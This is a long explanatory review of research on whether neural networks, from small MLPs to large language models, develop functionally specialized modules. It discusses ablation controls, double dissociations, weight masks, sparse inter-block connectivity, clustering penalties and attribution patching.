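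The 5- and 6-point drops are hard to interpret without a random-ablation control. If removing 500 randomly chosen neurons also lowers the score on each subject by about 5 points, the off-diagonal drops probably come from losing that many neurons, whichever ones they are. If random removal has almost no effect, the network does use some of the chemistry neurons for history. If random removal lowered the chemistry score by 40 points, the supposed chemistry neurons would matter no more to chemistry than random ones. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, since a network can be much more sensitive to damage in one layer than in another.

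*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* divides image classifiers into groups of neurons by spectral clustering, then compares the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group of no special importance would do more damage than all 19 about one time in twenty. To judge a whole network, the paper converts each group's rank into a fraction p, which is small for the most important groups, and averages −log p, which gives extra weight to the few groups near the top.

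Even when the groups were built from weights alone, more of them were unusually important than chance would predict. The groups were not always more important on average than random ones, however, so a network can have a few groups that matter a great deal among many that are no different from a random selection. Neurons within a group also tended to respond to the same features of an image, although the groups did not correspond to the classes the networks were trained to recognise.

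A strong diagonal shows that each set of neurons is necessary for its own capability and mostly unnecessary for the others in the matrix. Switching off the chemistry neurons may leave history intact but damage arithmetic, and the matrix won't show this if it has no column for arithmetic. The matrix also doesn't show that any set is sufficient for its capability, because the chemistry neurons may depend on all the neurons that stayed switched on.

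### Can two abilities come apart without modules?

Neuropsychologists call the diagonal pattern a double dissociation and have argued about it for decades. One patient can do the first task but not the second, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, can do the second but not the first. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 called the pattern "conclusive proof" that a function is specific to one area. In one well-known pair of patients, HM could repeat a string of digits normally but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory, and KF had the reverse problem.

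Two patients are needed because one may show only that some tasks are harder than others. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking also needs the knee but puts less strain on it.

Comparing two patients can still mislead if their injuries differ in severity. Suppose a single system handles both reading and arithmetic. Light damage leaves reading at 95% and arithmetic at 70%, while heavy damage leaves reading at 10% and arithmetic at 30%. The first patient seems to have an arithmetic problem and the second a reading problem, but the second is worse at both. Davies credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with the stricter condition that, on each task, the patient who is supposed to be impaired must do significantly worse than the other patient. For a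 damage matrix, this means comparing the numbers down each column as well as along each row. For example, removing the chemistry neurons should reduce chemistry performance more than removing the history neurons does.

An artificial network posed a more serious challenge. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had, in his view, no separable components. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that removing connections between the letters and a hidden layer mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on the right meaning, mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones. The network had no module for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features in their coded meanings and so relied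 more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size and found enough variation to raise concerns about drawing conclusions from single patients. Malharin and colleagues found similar variation in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies were worse at concrete words. One copy of each kind would have formed a double dissociation, although both had the same amount of damage to the same set of connections. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only concrete-word deficits, so the network did have a partial division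 of labour, as Malharin and colleagues acknowledge.

Bullinaria replies that Plaut's disagreement with the traditional view is mostly about the word "module". The two lesion sites contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so in a looser sense each is specialized. Bullinaria also argues that many double dissociations in simulations are side effects of small networks. The input to an output neuron is a sum of many contributions, some of which cancel. In a network with 30 hidden neurons, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one connection could change the answer in almost any direction. With 100 hidden neurons this was rare, and the apparent double dissociations tended to become single ones as networks grew.

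Some double dissociations remained. Bullinaria trained a network on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 that did not, and presented the irregular items about 30 times as often. With suitable amounts of damage, removing hidden neurons produced the opposite pattern of loss from removing connections. This result required careful balancing, but frequent irregular items are common in natural language.

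Davies accepts that lesions can produce a double dissociation between two abilities in a system without modules, but denies that this undermines the method. A double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, but it is evidence for them to the extent that they explain it better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that both tasks use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees. Another is that the tasks correspond to different points on a continuous map. For example, one patient may be blind 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another 15 degrees from it, even though there is no separate module for each angle.

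Lesions can also miss modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules. Chater concludes that double dissociations can't serve as a general principle for discovering modules, but adds that even a single dissociation can be valuable if it rules out whole classes of model.

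Experimenters can test for functional modules more thoroughly in artificial networks than neurologists can in patients. They can choose the lesion, repeat it many times on identical copies of the network, and average out the accidents that a single patient would show. They can also switch off everything except the suspected module and see whether it still performs its function, which no neurologist can do.

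### Finding a module with a weight mask

Csordás and colleagues designed their weight masks for that last test. They trained a network until it solved its task, froze its weights, and gave each weight a switch. Then they trained only the switches, using one part of the original task.

The switches have to be strictly on or off. If a mask could multiply weights by any number, it could turn the network into one that computes something else. But ordinary training needs to know how a small change in each setting would affect the loss, and a switch has no small changes. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each switch an adjustable number l and let chance decide its position, using a function called the Gumbel-Sigmoid:

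s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant set to 1. The weight stays on if s is above 0.5, which happens when l is greater than log(log U₁ / log U₂), or equivalently when U₁ is greater than U₂ raised to the power eˡ. For a given U₂, the chance of this is 1 − U₂^(eˡ). Averaged over all values of U₂, it is 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1), which equals σ(l). A weight with l = 0 therefore stays on half the time. All the switches start at l = 2.2, which keeps a weight on 90% of the time.

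The network runs with the on/off values, but training uses the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient for l as if the switch had the smooth value s. The loss also includes a penalty, α times the sum of all the l values, that pushes switches off unless they are needed for the task. After training, each switch stays on if σ(l) is above 0.5.

If α is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't use, and two tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too high, the mask loses weights the task needs. To set α, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the complete task, raised α until performance began to drop, and then lowered it slightly.

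Applying the mask shows whether its weights are sufficient for the chosen task. Inverting the mask turns off exactly those weights and leaves all others on. The weights are necessary if the chosen task then fails, and exclusive to that task if the other one survives. The inversion only works well when the two tasks use completely separate weights, because turning off one shared weight can be enough to spoil the other task.

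To measure overlap, they used two ratios:

IoU = weights in both masks / weights in either mask

IoMin = weights in both masks / weights in the smaller mask

IoU stands for intersection over union and IoMin for intersection over minimum. Both are 0 when the tasks share no weights and 1 when the masks are identical. They can differ greatly when one mask is much larger than the other. If a 100-weight module lies wholly inside a 380-weight one, the masks have 100 weights in common and 380 in total, so IoU is 100/380, or 0.26, while IoMin is 100/100, or 1. IoU alone would make the tasks look mostly separate, although the larger module contains every weight in the smaller one.

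Training a mask may create an ability instead of finding one, since earlier work had shown that masks can get non-trivial performance out of networks with random, untrained weights. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only the first or only the second half of the layers. If the mask had built a new mechanism, the masked layers should not have worked with the unmasked ones. Performance dropped only slightly for almost all networks, except a large feedforward network with its early layers masked, which they suspect had been combining several redundant pathways. The masks were also stable, with an average IoU of 93% between two masks trained for the same pair of image classes.

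### Separate weights for the same sum

In the double addition experiment, the network computes two sums, a + b and c + d, so it performs the same function twice with separate inputs and outputs. In another of the experiments, the network either adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input, so the functions differ but share all their number inputs and outputs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "first" and "second" refer to the first and second task in each pair. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network.

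| Network | Accuracy on | Only first task's weights | First task's weights removed | Only second task's weights | Second task's weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, double addition | a + b | 100 | 20 | 1 | 92 |
| | c + d | 1 | 94 | 100 | 21 |
| LSTM, double addition | a + b | 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| | c + d | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Feedforward, add or multiply | addition | 100 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
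| | multiplication | 0 | 69 | 100 | 17 |
| LSTM, add or multiply | addition | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | multiplication | 3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |

In all four cases, the weights each mask selected were sufficient for their own task and useless for the other. Inverting the masks, which removes those weights, gave different results across the cases. With double addition, removing the weights for one sum left performance on the other nearly intact. With addition and multiplication, the LSTM could no longer do either operation, whichever set of weights was removed. The feedforward network kept 69% of its accuracy on multiplication without the addition weights, but only 20% on addition without the multiplication weights.

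The difference in module size partly explains this, since multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. As in the illustration of 100 and 380 weights, IoU could not have exceeded 0.26 even if every addition weight had also served multiplication. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues see some tendency to specialize, though possibly not enough to stop training on one operation from disrupting the other.

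When the feedforward network had only its addition weights, it tended to add even when instructed to multiply. In the same test, the LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

The weights did specialize, but the networks learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs, when one adder could have served both. An LSTM that received the pairs one after the other also learned addition twice, so the duplication wasn't caused by having to do both additions at once. Whether tasks shared weights depended more on the location of their inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were.

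Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. In a standard network, the weights that move the data also transform it, so keeping the format constant is hard to learn. To check that the method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

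Deleting the weights that a mask finds for a task does not always remove the network's ability to do it. Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers whole, and the networks still scored about 90% on both sums. They infer that the hidden layers contain several sub-networks that can each solve the problem, and say the cause is unclear. The mask had found weights that were sufficient for the sum, but other hidden weights could compute it nearly as well when the input and output layers were intact.

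### Digits, commands and photographs

A network also shared few weights between tasks when it learned them in sequence. In permuted MNIST, each task uses the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. A new first layer can undo the scrambling, so all the later layers could be reused. To make this reuse easier, Csordás and colleagues reset the first layer for every task and never froze it. In the later layers, they froze the weights each task used and let the next task choose between those and the free weights. Sharing stayed below 20% until a layer ran out of free weights, whereas full reuse would have given 100%. Sharing rose significantly in the later layers when they initialized the masks to strongly favor old weights, but that requires knowing in advance what should be reused.

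SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, tests whether a network reuses rules. For example, the command "jump twice" should produce JUMP JUMP. The researchers trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of commands, so that the networks could learn all the rules. Then they trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other actions appeared in combinations. This set still used all the rules, so if "jump twice" relied on the same weights as "walk twice", the mask should have kept them. But accuracy on combinations with "jump" fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights that produce the JUMP token.

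Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than general rules. Transformers trained on school mathematics behaved similarly, as masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard problems of the same type. These models were small and trained from scratch on narrow data, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

Image classifiers seemed the most likely to share features between classes, because cats, dogs and horses all have edges, fur and legs. The researchers trained masks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class each time. They kept the output layer's connections to the missing class, so any drop in that class's accuracy had to come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in a 110-layer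 network. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell only slightly. Without dropout, the simple network's drops in accuracy were roughly 30–40% smaller. The masked networks relied on the features that remained and mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships, probably because all three tend to have blue backgrounds.

Those figures probably overstate how exclusive the weights were. When a mask is trained without any aeroplanes, any tendency to predict "aeroplane" counts as an error. Training therefore favours switching off the weights that cause this tendency, including some that other classes could use but don't need, as well as weights that have become idle.

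## Does a modular wiring diagram produce modular function?

Modular wiring does not by itself produce modular function, at least in the small networks where researchers have been able to control the wiring. The clearest evidence comes from Béna and Goodman, who found that two recurrent blocks kept separate functions only when very few connections joined them.

### Two blocks with a controlled number of links

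Béna and Goodman first posted the work in 2021 as *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* and published a much expanded version in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. In the main experiment, each block has 25 neurons, all connected to one another. There are 625 possible connections in each direction between the blocks, and the experimenters include only a fraction p of them. Each block receives its own handwritten digit, and the network runs for two to five time steps before it produces an output.

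If the two digits are both odd or both even, the network must output one of them, and if they differ in parity it must output the other. (Pairs of equal digits make the two cases slightly unbalanced, so the networks also had to output the digit that the rule left out.) The network therefore has to recognise both digits, but each block needs only the parity of the other block's digit.

In this design Q depends on p alone. If each block has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the blocks and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Half would be inside by chance, which gives

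Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

A network with a Q of 0.4 is very modular by the usual standards, but it still has about 69 connections between modules in each direction.

### Measuring which block knows which digit

Béna and Goodman used three tests of specialization. For the probing test, they froze the trained network and trained a small second network to name one of the digits from one block's activity. For the ablation test, they trained a readout to name the digits from both blocks, then blanked out one block to see which digit's accuracy dropped. The third test checked whether a block's activity was more similar between examples that share one digit than between examples in general. In the 2021 version, they had used weight masks and retraining through a narrow bottleneck instead of the first two tests.

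All three tests feed the same formula. They rescale each result so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, then take the difference between a block's scores for the two digits:

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

Here F₀ is the first block's score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and F₁ is the same difference for the second block. Suppose the probe reads each block's own digit with 90% accuracy and the other block's digit with 30%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.22, and F is 0.67. If the probe read both digits from both blocks with 90% accuracy, F would be 0, however well the network performed its task.

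All three tests showed that specialization stayed weak until Q neared its maximum of 0.5. Their agreement matters because specialization has no standard definition. According to the 2021 version, clear specialization appeared only with fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between blocks, or a Q above 0.49. For blocks of 25 neurons, 1% would be about six connections each way. Weight masks began to detect some specialization at a Q of around 0.4, but little or none at 0.35.

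### How a few connections entangle two blocks

Q counts connections, but the blocks become entangled through the information those connections carry. Identifying one digit out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. At each time step, a connection passes on a number that can take many values, so a handful of connections can easily carry the digit's identity as well as its parity. The loss doesn't penalize sending the extra information. More connections also made the networks more accurate, so training could improve performance by using them.

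Because the blocks are densely wired internally, a few links between them are enough to connect every neuron in one to every neuron in the other by a short route. A signal anywhere in the first block can reach a neuron with an outgoing link in one step, cross to the second block in the next, and reach every neuron there in a third.

Béna and Goodman saw this happen by measuring specialization at every time step and varying when the blocks could communicate. With many connections, specialization collapsed as soon as communication began, then stayed level. They suspected that it levelled off because the images did not change, leaving the blocks nothing new to send after the first exchange. To check, they added noise that varied between steps, so that each step gave new evidence about the digits. Specialization then kept falling throughout the run, and fell faster with more noise.

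In another variation, each digit appeared at a random moment, with only noise before it. A block whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other block's digit, then switched when its own appeared. So a block can be specialized at one step and not at the next, and a single score for the whole network does not show this change.

### Do the clusters in ordinary networks have distinct jobs?

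Béna and Goodman built the blocks into their networks by hand. Ordinary image classifiers have only faint clusters, which spectral clustering finds in their weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Shlomi Hod, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested whether these clusters have specialized functions. As described in the discussion of ablation, removing a cluster was unusually harmful more often than chance would predict. The size of the effects and their distribution across classes are better evidence of whether the clusters are specialized.

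To compare clusters with random groups, Hod and colleagues calculated 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a real cluster and μ is the average damage from removing random groups. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference. They calculated the same score for the gap in accuracy loss between the most and least affected classes. Removing a cluster devoted to certain classes would produce an unusually large gap. The table gives the results for clusters built from the weights of the whole network.

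| Network | Average −log p for damage (0.98 by chance) | Damage compared with random groups | Gap between classes compared with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In three of the five networks, the typical cluster mattered less than a random group. The 0.68 for VGG on CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly half the damage of a random group. The high values in the first column come from a minority of clusters that mattered a great deal.

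The last column is below 1 for every network. Where the clusters did little damage, this may be partly because a small loss leaves little room for a gap. That explanation fits VGG-16 less well, since its clusters did about one and a half times the damage of random groups and still spread it more evenly over the classes. Those clusters seem to matter for most kinds of image.

The neurons in a cluster responded to similar visual features, but the effect was small for most networks. Hod and colleagues generated the image that most excited each cluster. On their scale, a single image usually excited a real cluster only a few per cent more than a random group.

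Hod and colleagues also expected clusters built from the correlations between neurons' activity to be better than clusters built from weights, because activity shows the network at work. They saw no clear difference overall, which is some of the best evidence that wiring is related to function. In VGG on CIFAR-10, however, one image could excite an activity-based cluster about twice as strongly as a random group, while the weight-based clusters did no better than random groups, or worse. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for finding groups of neurons worth studying further, but say it can't identify which sub-task a group performs.

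### Training networks to form clusters

If ordinary training produces only faint clusters, one can train a network to have clearer ones. Filan and colleagues did this by adding the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues from spectral clustering to the loss. The smaller these eigenvalues are, the more easily the graph divides, and one can calculate how each weight affects them, so training can reduce them.

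The penalty was tested on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on shrunken images of digits. Among pruned networks, it lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. With the penalty, seven in ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies, compared with four in ten without it. Without pruning, accuracy held up and the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, to 8.14. In those networks, the penalty seems to have changed the mix of large and small weights more than their arrangement.

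A method that needs less computation also worked. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave every hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After normal training, the MLPs were more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, though the same method had little effect on convolutional networks. These experiments show that a network can do its task with more clustered wiring, but none of them tested what the clusters did, so it remains open whether the clusters divide up the task.

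Interpretability researchers have since taken up the question, because a clustered network would be easier to study if one could examine each cluster alone. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes longer connections more heavily. It also periodically swaps neurons' positions to bring strongly connected ones closer together. A network trained this way to add two numbers modulo 59 looked like a tree with three roots, where an ordinary network would have been a tangle. The diagram shows which neurons are in use, but to learn whether each branch has its own function, one still has to remove a branch and see what fails.

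*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) raises the related worry that penalizing distance could distort circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour, and make them harder to find, unless the swaps happen to bring together neurons that serve the same sub-task. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the length penalty to networks that learn to act from rewards. It treats finding the modules and working out their functions as further steps, which is sensible because the penalty acts only on weights.

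The most direct answer comes from Golechha and colleagues, whose conclusion changed. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha, Cope and Schoots trained networks with an "enmeshment loss" that discourages clusters from interacting. They reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes of CIFAR-10. Golechha and colleagues made the same claim in the first version of their 2025 paper, but in another summary of that paper they write that their clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

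The accounts agree only that circuits get smaller, and a circuit can shrink without becoming specialized. When few connections run between clusters, fewer neurons can influence any given answer, so there is less to trace and the network is easier to interpret. But every cluster may still contribute to every class, so smaller circuits don't much help someone who wants to remove one class by deleting one cluster.

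### Can activity divide before the weights do?

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, Yuki Tomoda, Ichiro Tsuda and Yutaka Yamaguti tested the reverse by training recurrent networks for separate function and seeing whether separate wiring followed. They split the neurons into two equal groups and penalized the mutual information between them, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the activity of the other. A second network estimated this quantity during training.

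In one task, the network had to remember the states of two independent on/off switches, each controlled by its own brief input pulses. In the other, it received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. Tomoda and colleagues compared Q calculated from the activity with Q calculated from the weights, dividing the network into the two groups. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Task and training | Q from activity | Q from weights |
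|---|---|---|
| Two switches, with the penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Two chaotic signals, with the penalty | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Two chaotic signals, with the penalty but no L2 regularization | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Without the penalty, Q computed from activity was about zero on the switch task, and the networks performed that task equally well with or without the penalty. A split in function therefore did not hurt performance, but nothing in ordinary training favored one that matched the two groups.

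The two columns are not on a common scale, because a table of correlations and a table of weights have different ranges of typical values. Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem. Removing L2 regularization, which shrinks all the weights, left the activity as divided as before but almost erased the division in the weights. This is probably because connections that no longer matter stay in place unless something shrinks them, so without regularization the wiring can look undivided long after the activity has divided.

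Q from activity also rose before Q from the weights. On the switch task it climbed within about 300 training steps, and Q from the weights followed slowly. Tomoda and colleagues take this as a sign that function shapes structure during learning. But the penalty acted directly on activity, so we would expect activity to respond first, and we can infer little from the order about networks without such a penalty.

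In 10 of the 20 runs on the switch task, the weights never formed clear groups. In one failed run that the researchers examined closely, the second group handled both switches, while the first had lost most of its connections and carried mainly random noise. Because noise shares little information with anything, the run kept the penalty low without dividing the work between the groups.

### Following paths of several steps

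A graph of weights records which neurons connect directly, but a signal usually passes through several connections before it affects the network's output. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) argue in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* that this is one reason structure and function diverge, and that one should add up the effects along whole paths.

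The earlier six-neuron network, with eight connections of weight 1, shows how much the paths can matter. It could double only one input at a time, because each input also reached the wrong output. Suppose two weights change to −1, the one from the second input to the second hidden neuron and the one from there to the second output. The first input's two routes to the second output are then worth 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1), which cancel, while its two routes to the first output add up to 2. Likewise, the second input's routes cancel at the first output and add up to 2 at the second. The network can now double both numbers at once without interference, although a graph built from absolute weights is unchanged.

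Multiplying a table of weights by itself does this addition for every pair of neurons, and the kth power of the table gives the total for all paths of k steps. Sharma and colleagues combine the powers into one table, a truncated version of what mathematicians call the resolvent:

R = Σ (αW/λ)ᵏ, for k = 2 to L + 1

W is the matrix of all the weights, λ is its largest eigenvalue, and α, set to 0.8, reduces the influence of longer paths. L is the number of time steps. The shortest path from input to output has two steps, and the longest path possible within L time steps has L + 1 steps.

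They tested R on recurrent networks with 16 inputs in four groups. The simplest task was to report the average of each group over five time steps, and other tasks required subtracting, adding or multiplying the averages. For each task they worked out which inputs ought to influence which outputs. The correlations between R and this ideal pattern were 0.99, 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92 for the four tasks, while those for the weights between hidden neurons were between 0.03 and 0.24.

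That gap probably overstates R's advantage a little. Hidden neurons have no natural order, so weights that formed four perfect clusters would still correlate badly with the ideal pattern if each cluster's neurons were scattered through the list. Spectral clustering would find such clusters regardless of the order. The low correlations therefore show that one can't read the task off the raw table of hidden weights, but not that the weights have no clusters.

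The separate powers of W also show when information moves. Sharma and colleagues fed a network the real signal at alternate time steps and noise in between. The four groups appeared clearly in paths with an even number of steps, which carried the signal, but only faintly in paths with an odd number. In another experiment, they penalized the paths between inputs and outputs during training instead of the individual weights. The best of these networks made smaller errors than the best ones trained with ordinary L1 regularization, despite having larger weights.

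Sharma and colleagues suggest that structural modularity becomes functional modularity only if paths of every length stay within blocks. They propose calculating R for networks with different degrees of structural modularity, which could show at what point structural modularity stops producing functional modularity. This fits Béna and Goodman's result, because a few connections between two dense blocks create many paths of three or more steps. But the tasks in the 2026 paper were modular by design, and the networks had a single recurrent layer. To apply the idea to a transformer or a mixture-of-experts model, someone would first have to decide what counts as a node and a connection.

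### When wiring does constrain function

If no path connects two blocks, neither can use information that only the other receives, however the network is trained. If even a few connections remain, whether the blocks function as separate modules depends on the task and on how much spare capacity the network has. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of simple linear modules, likewise argues that a modular architecture does not guarantee that the modules specialize.

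Béna and Goodman varied these conditions one at a time. When each block received its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the blocks. When both blocks received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on the size of the blocks. This makes sense because cutting connections does not stop a block from recognizing a digit it receives directly. The blocks divided the work only when each was too small to recognize both digits.

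Specialization also required the two digits to be unrelated. It disappeared when Béna and Goodman made the digits more likely to match, because each digit then gave a good deal of information about the other. The blocks specialized more when the digits were replaced with letters and each block's letters came from a different part of the alphabet. Real tasks are rarely as independent as two random digits. For example, Béna and Goodman note that horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones.

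Specialization also depends on how the network produces its answer. It increased when the blocks' output passed through a layer of five neurons and when the blocks shared an output layer. When each block had its own output layer and the more confident block decided the answer, one block often took over the decisions and learned both digits, while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman concede that this is also a division of labour, which their measures miss. The measures would also miss a function spread across parts of both blocks.

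Specialization was therefore strongest when neurons were scarce, links were few and inputs were unrelated. A large language model usually has spare neurons, and its tasks share most of their input because they all arrive as text. If the pattern carried over, moderate clustering in such a model's weights would be weak evidence of separate capabilities. This extrapolates from networks of a few dozen neurons that learned one task through supervised learning, and larger models trained on many tasks at once may develop specialized parts for reasons that could not arise in this experiment.

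## Do large language models develop functional modules?

Large language models develop small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter much more for some capabilities than for others. The separation is clear between languages and between grammar and arithmetic, but weak between academic subjects. How clear it looks also depends on how researchers choose the neurons and how they treat the parts that every task uses.

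Han and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for modules. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. They chose these four domains because neuroscientists associate each with its own network in the human brain.

### Scoring every neuron at once

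Each of these models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, too many to switch off one at a time for every task. Han and colleagues estimated the importance of all of them together with a method called attribution patching. Every test item is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers ran both prompts through the model and gave each neuron a score:

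score = (z₁ − z₂) × g

z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activity on the original and alternative prompts. The gradient g is how much a small increase in that activity would raise the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative.

Suppose one neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its g is 0.2, so its score is 0.4. Another neuron's activity differs by the same amount, but its output does not affect the choice of verb, so its g and its score are 0. A parsing neuron has an activity of 5 on both prompts and a g of 2. Its score is also 0 because its activity does not change, even though the model may be unable to read the sentence without it.

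The parsing neuron shows a limit of activation patching. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching finds the activity that handles the difference between the two prompts, so it misses general abilities that both prompts need equally. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so their scores leave out what neurons did at earlier tokens.

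The choice of alternative prompt can also affect which layers appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt about a fact: adding random noise and replacing words with similar ones. With noise, the feed-forward layers around layer 16 clearly stood out as the place where the model handled the fact, but they barely stood out when words were replaced.

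### Four domains in six models

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons and measured the overlap between tasks by IoU, the ratio used earlier for weight masks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that came close to matching the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

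Two random sets of 0.1% of a model's neurons would have an IoU of about 0.05%, so tasks in different domains overlap about sixty times more than expected by chance. This is probably partly because the top neurons of all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Two tasks from the same domain, with an IoU of 12.9%, share less than a quarter of their top neurons. Tasks overlap more within domains than across them, but no domain has a single set of neurons that all its tasks use.

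Some of the overlap within domains comes from nearly identical tasks. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", and eight of the twenty formal tasks are sums or products written in digits or words. Han and colleagues report that different kinds of task within one domain, such as arithmetic and code, still shared substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains.

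Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Each circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model ablated. Circuits for tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge, but they also overlapped little with one another. Still, the form circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Low overlap alone therefore does not prove that two capabilities are separate, because circuits that share few components can still do similar work.

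Han and colleagues checked their estimates by changing the neurons' activity directly. To test whether addition neurons matter for syllogisms, they ran a syllogism and gave the addition neurons the activity they would have had on the syllogism's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Changing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in the other domains. For social reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

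This kind of swap is a harsher test than deletion because it makes the chosen neurons push the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, this time setting the neurons either to their average activity or to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the chosen neurons | Activity swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
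|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern holds in every cell, but the losses are small. Zeroing a task's top neurons in this model lowers scores on the other tasks in the domain by at most 8.5 points on average.

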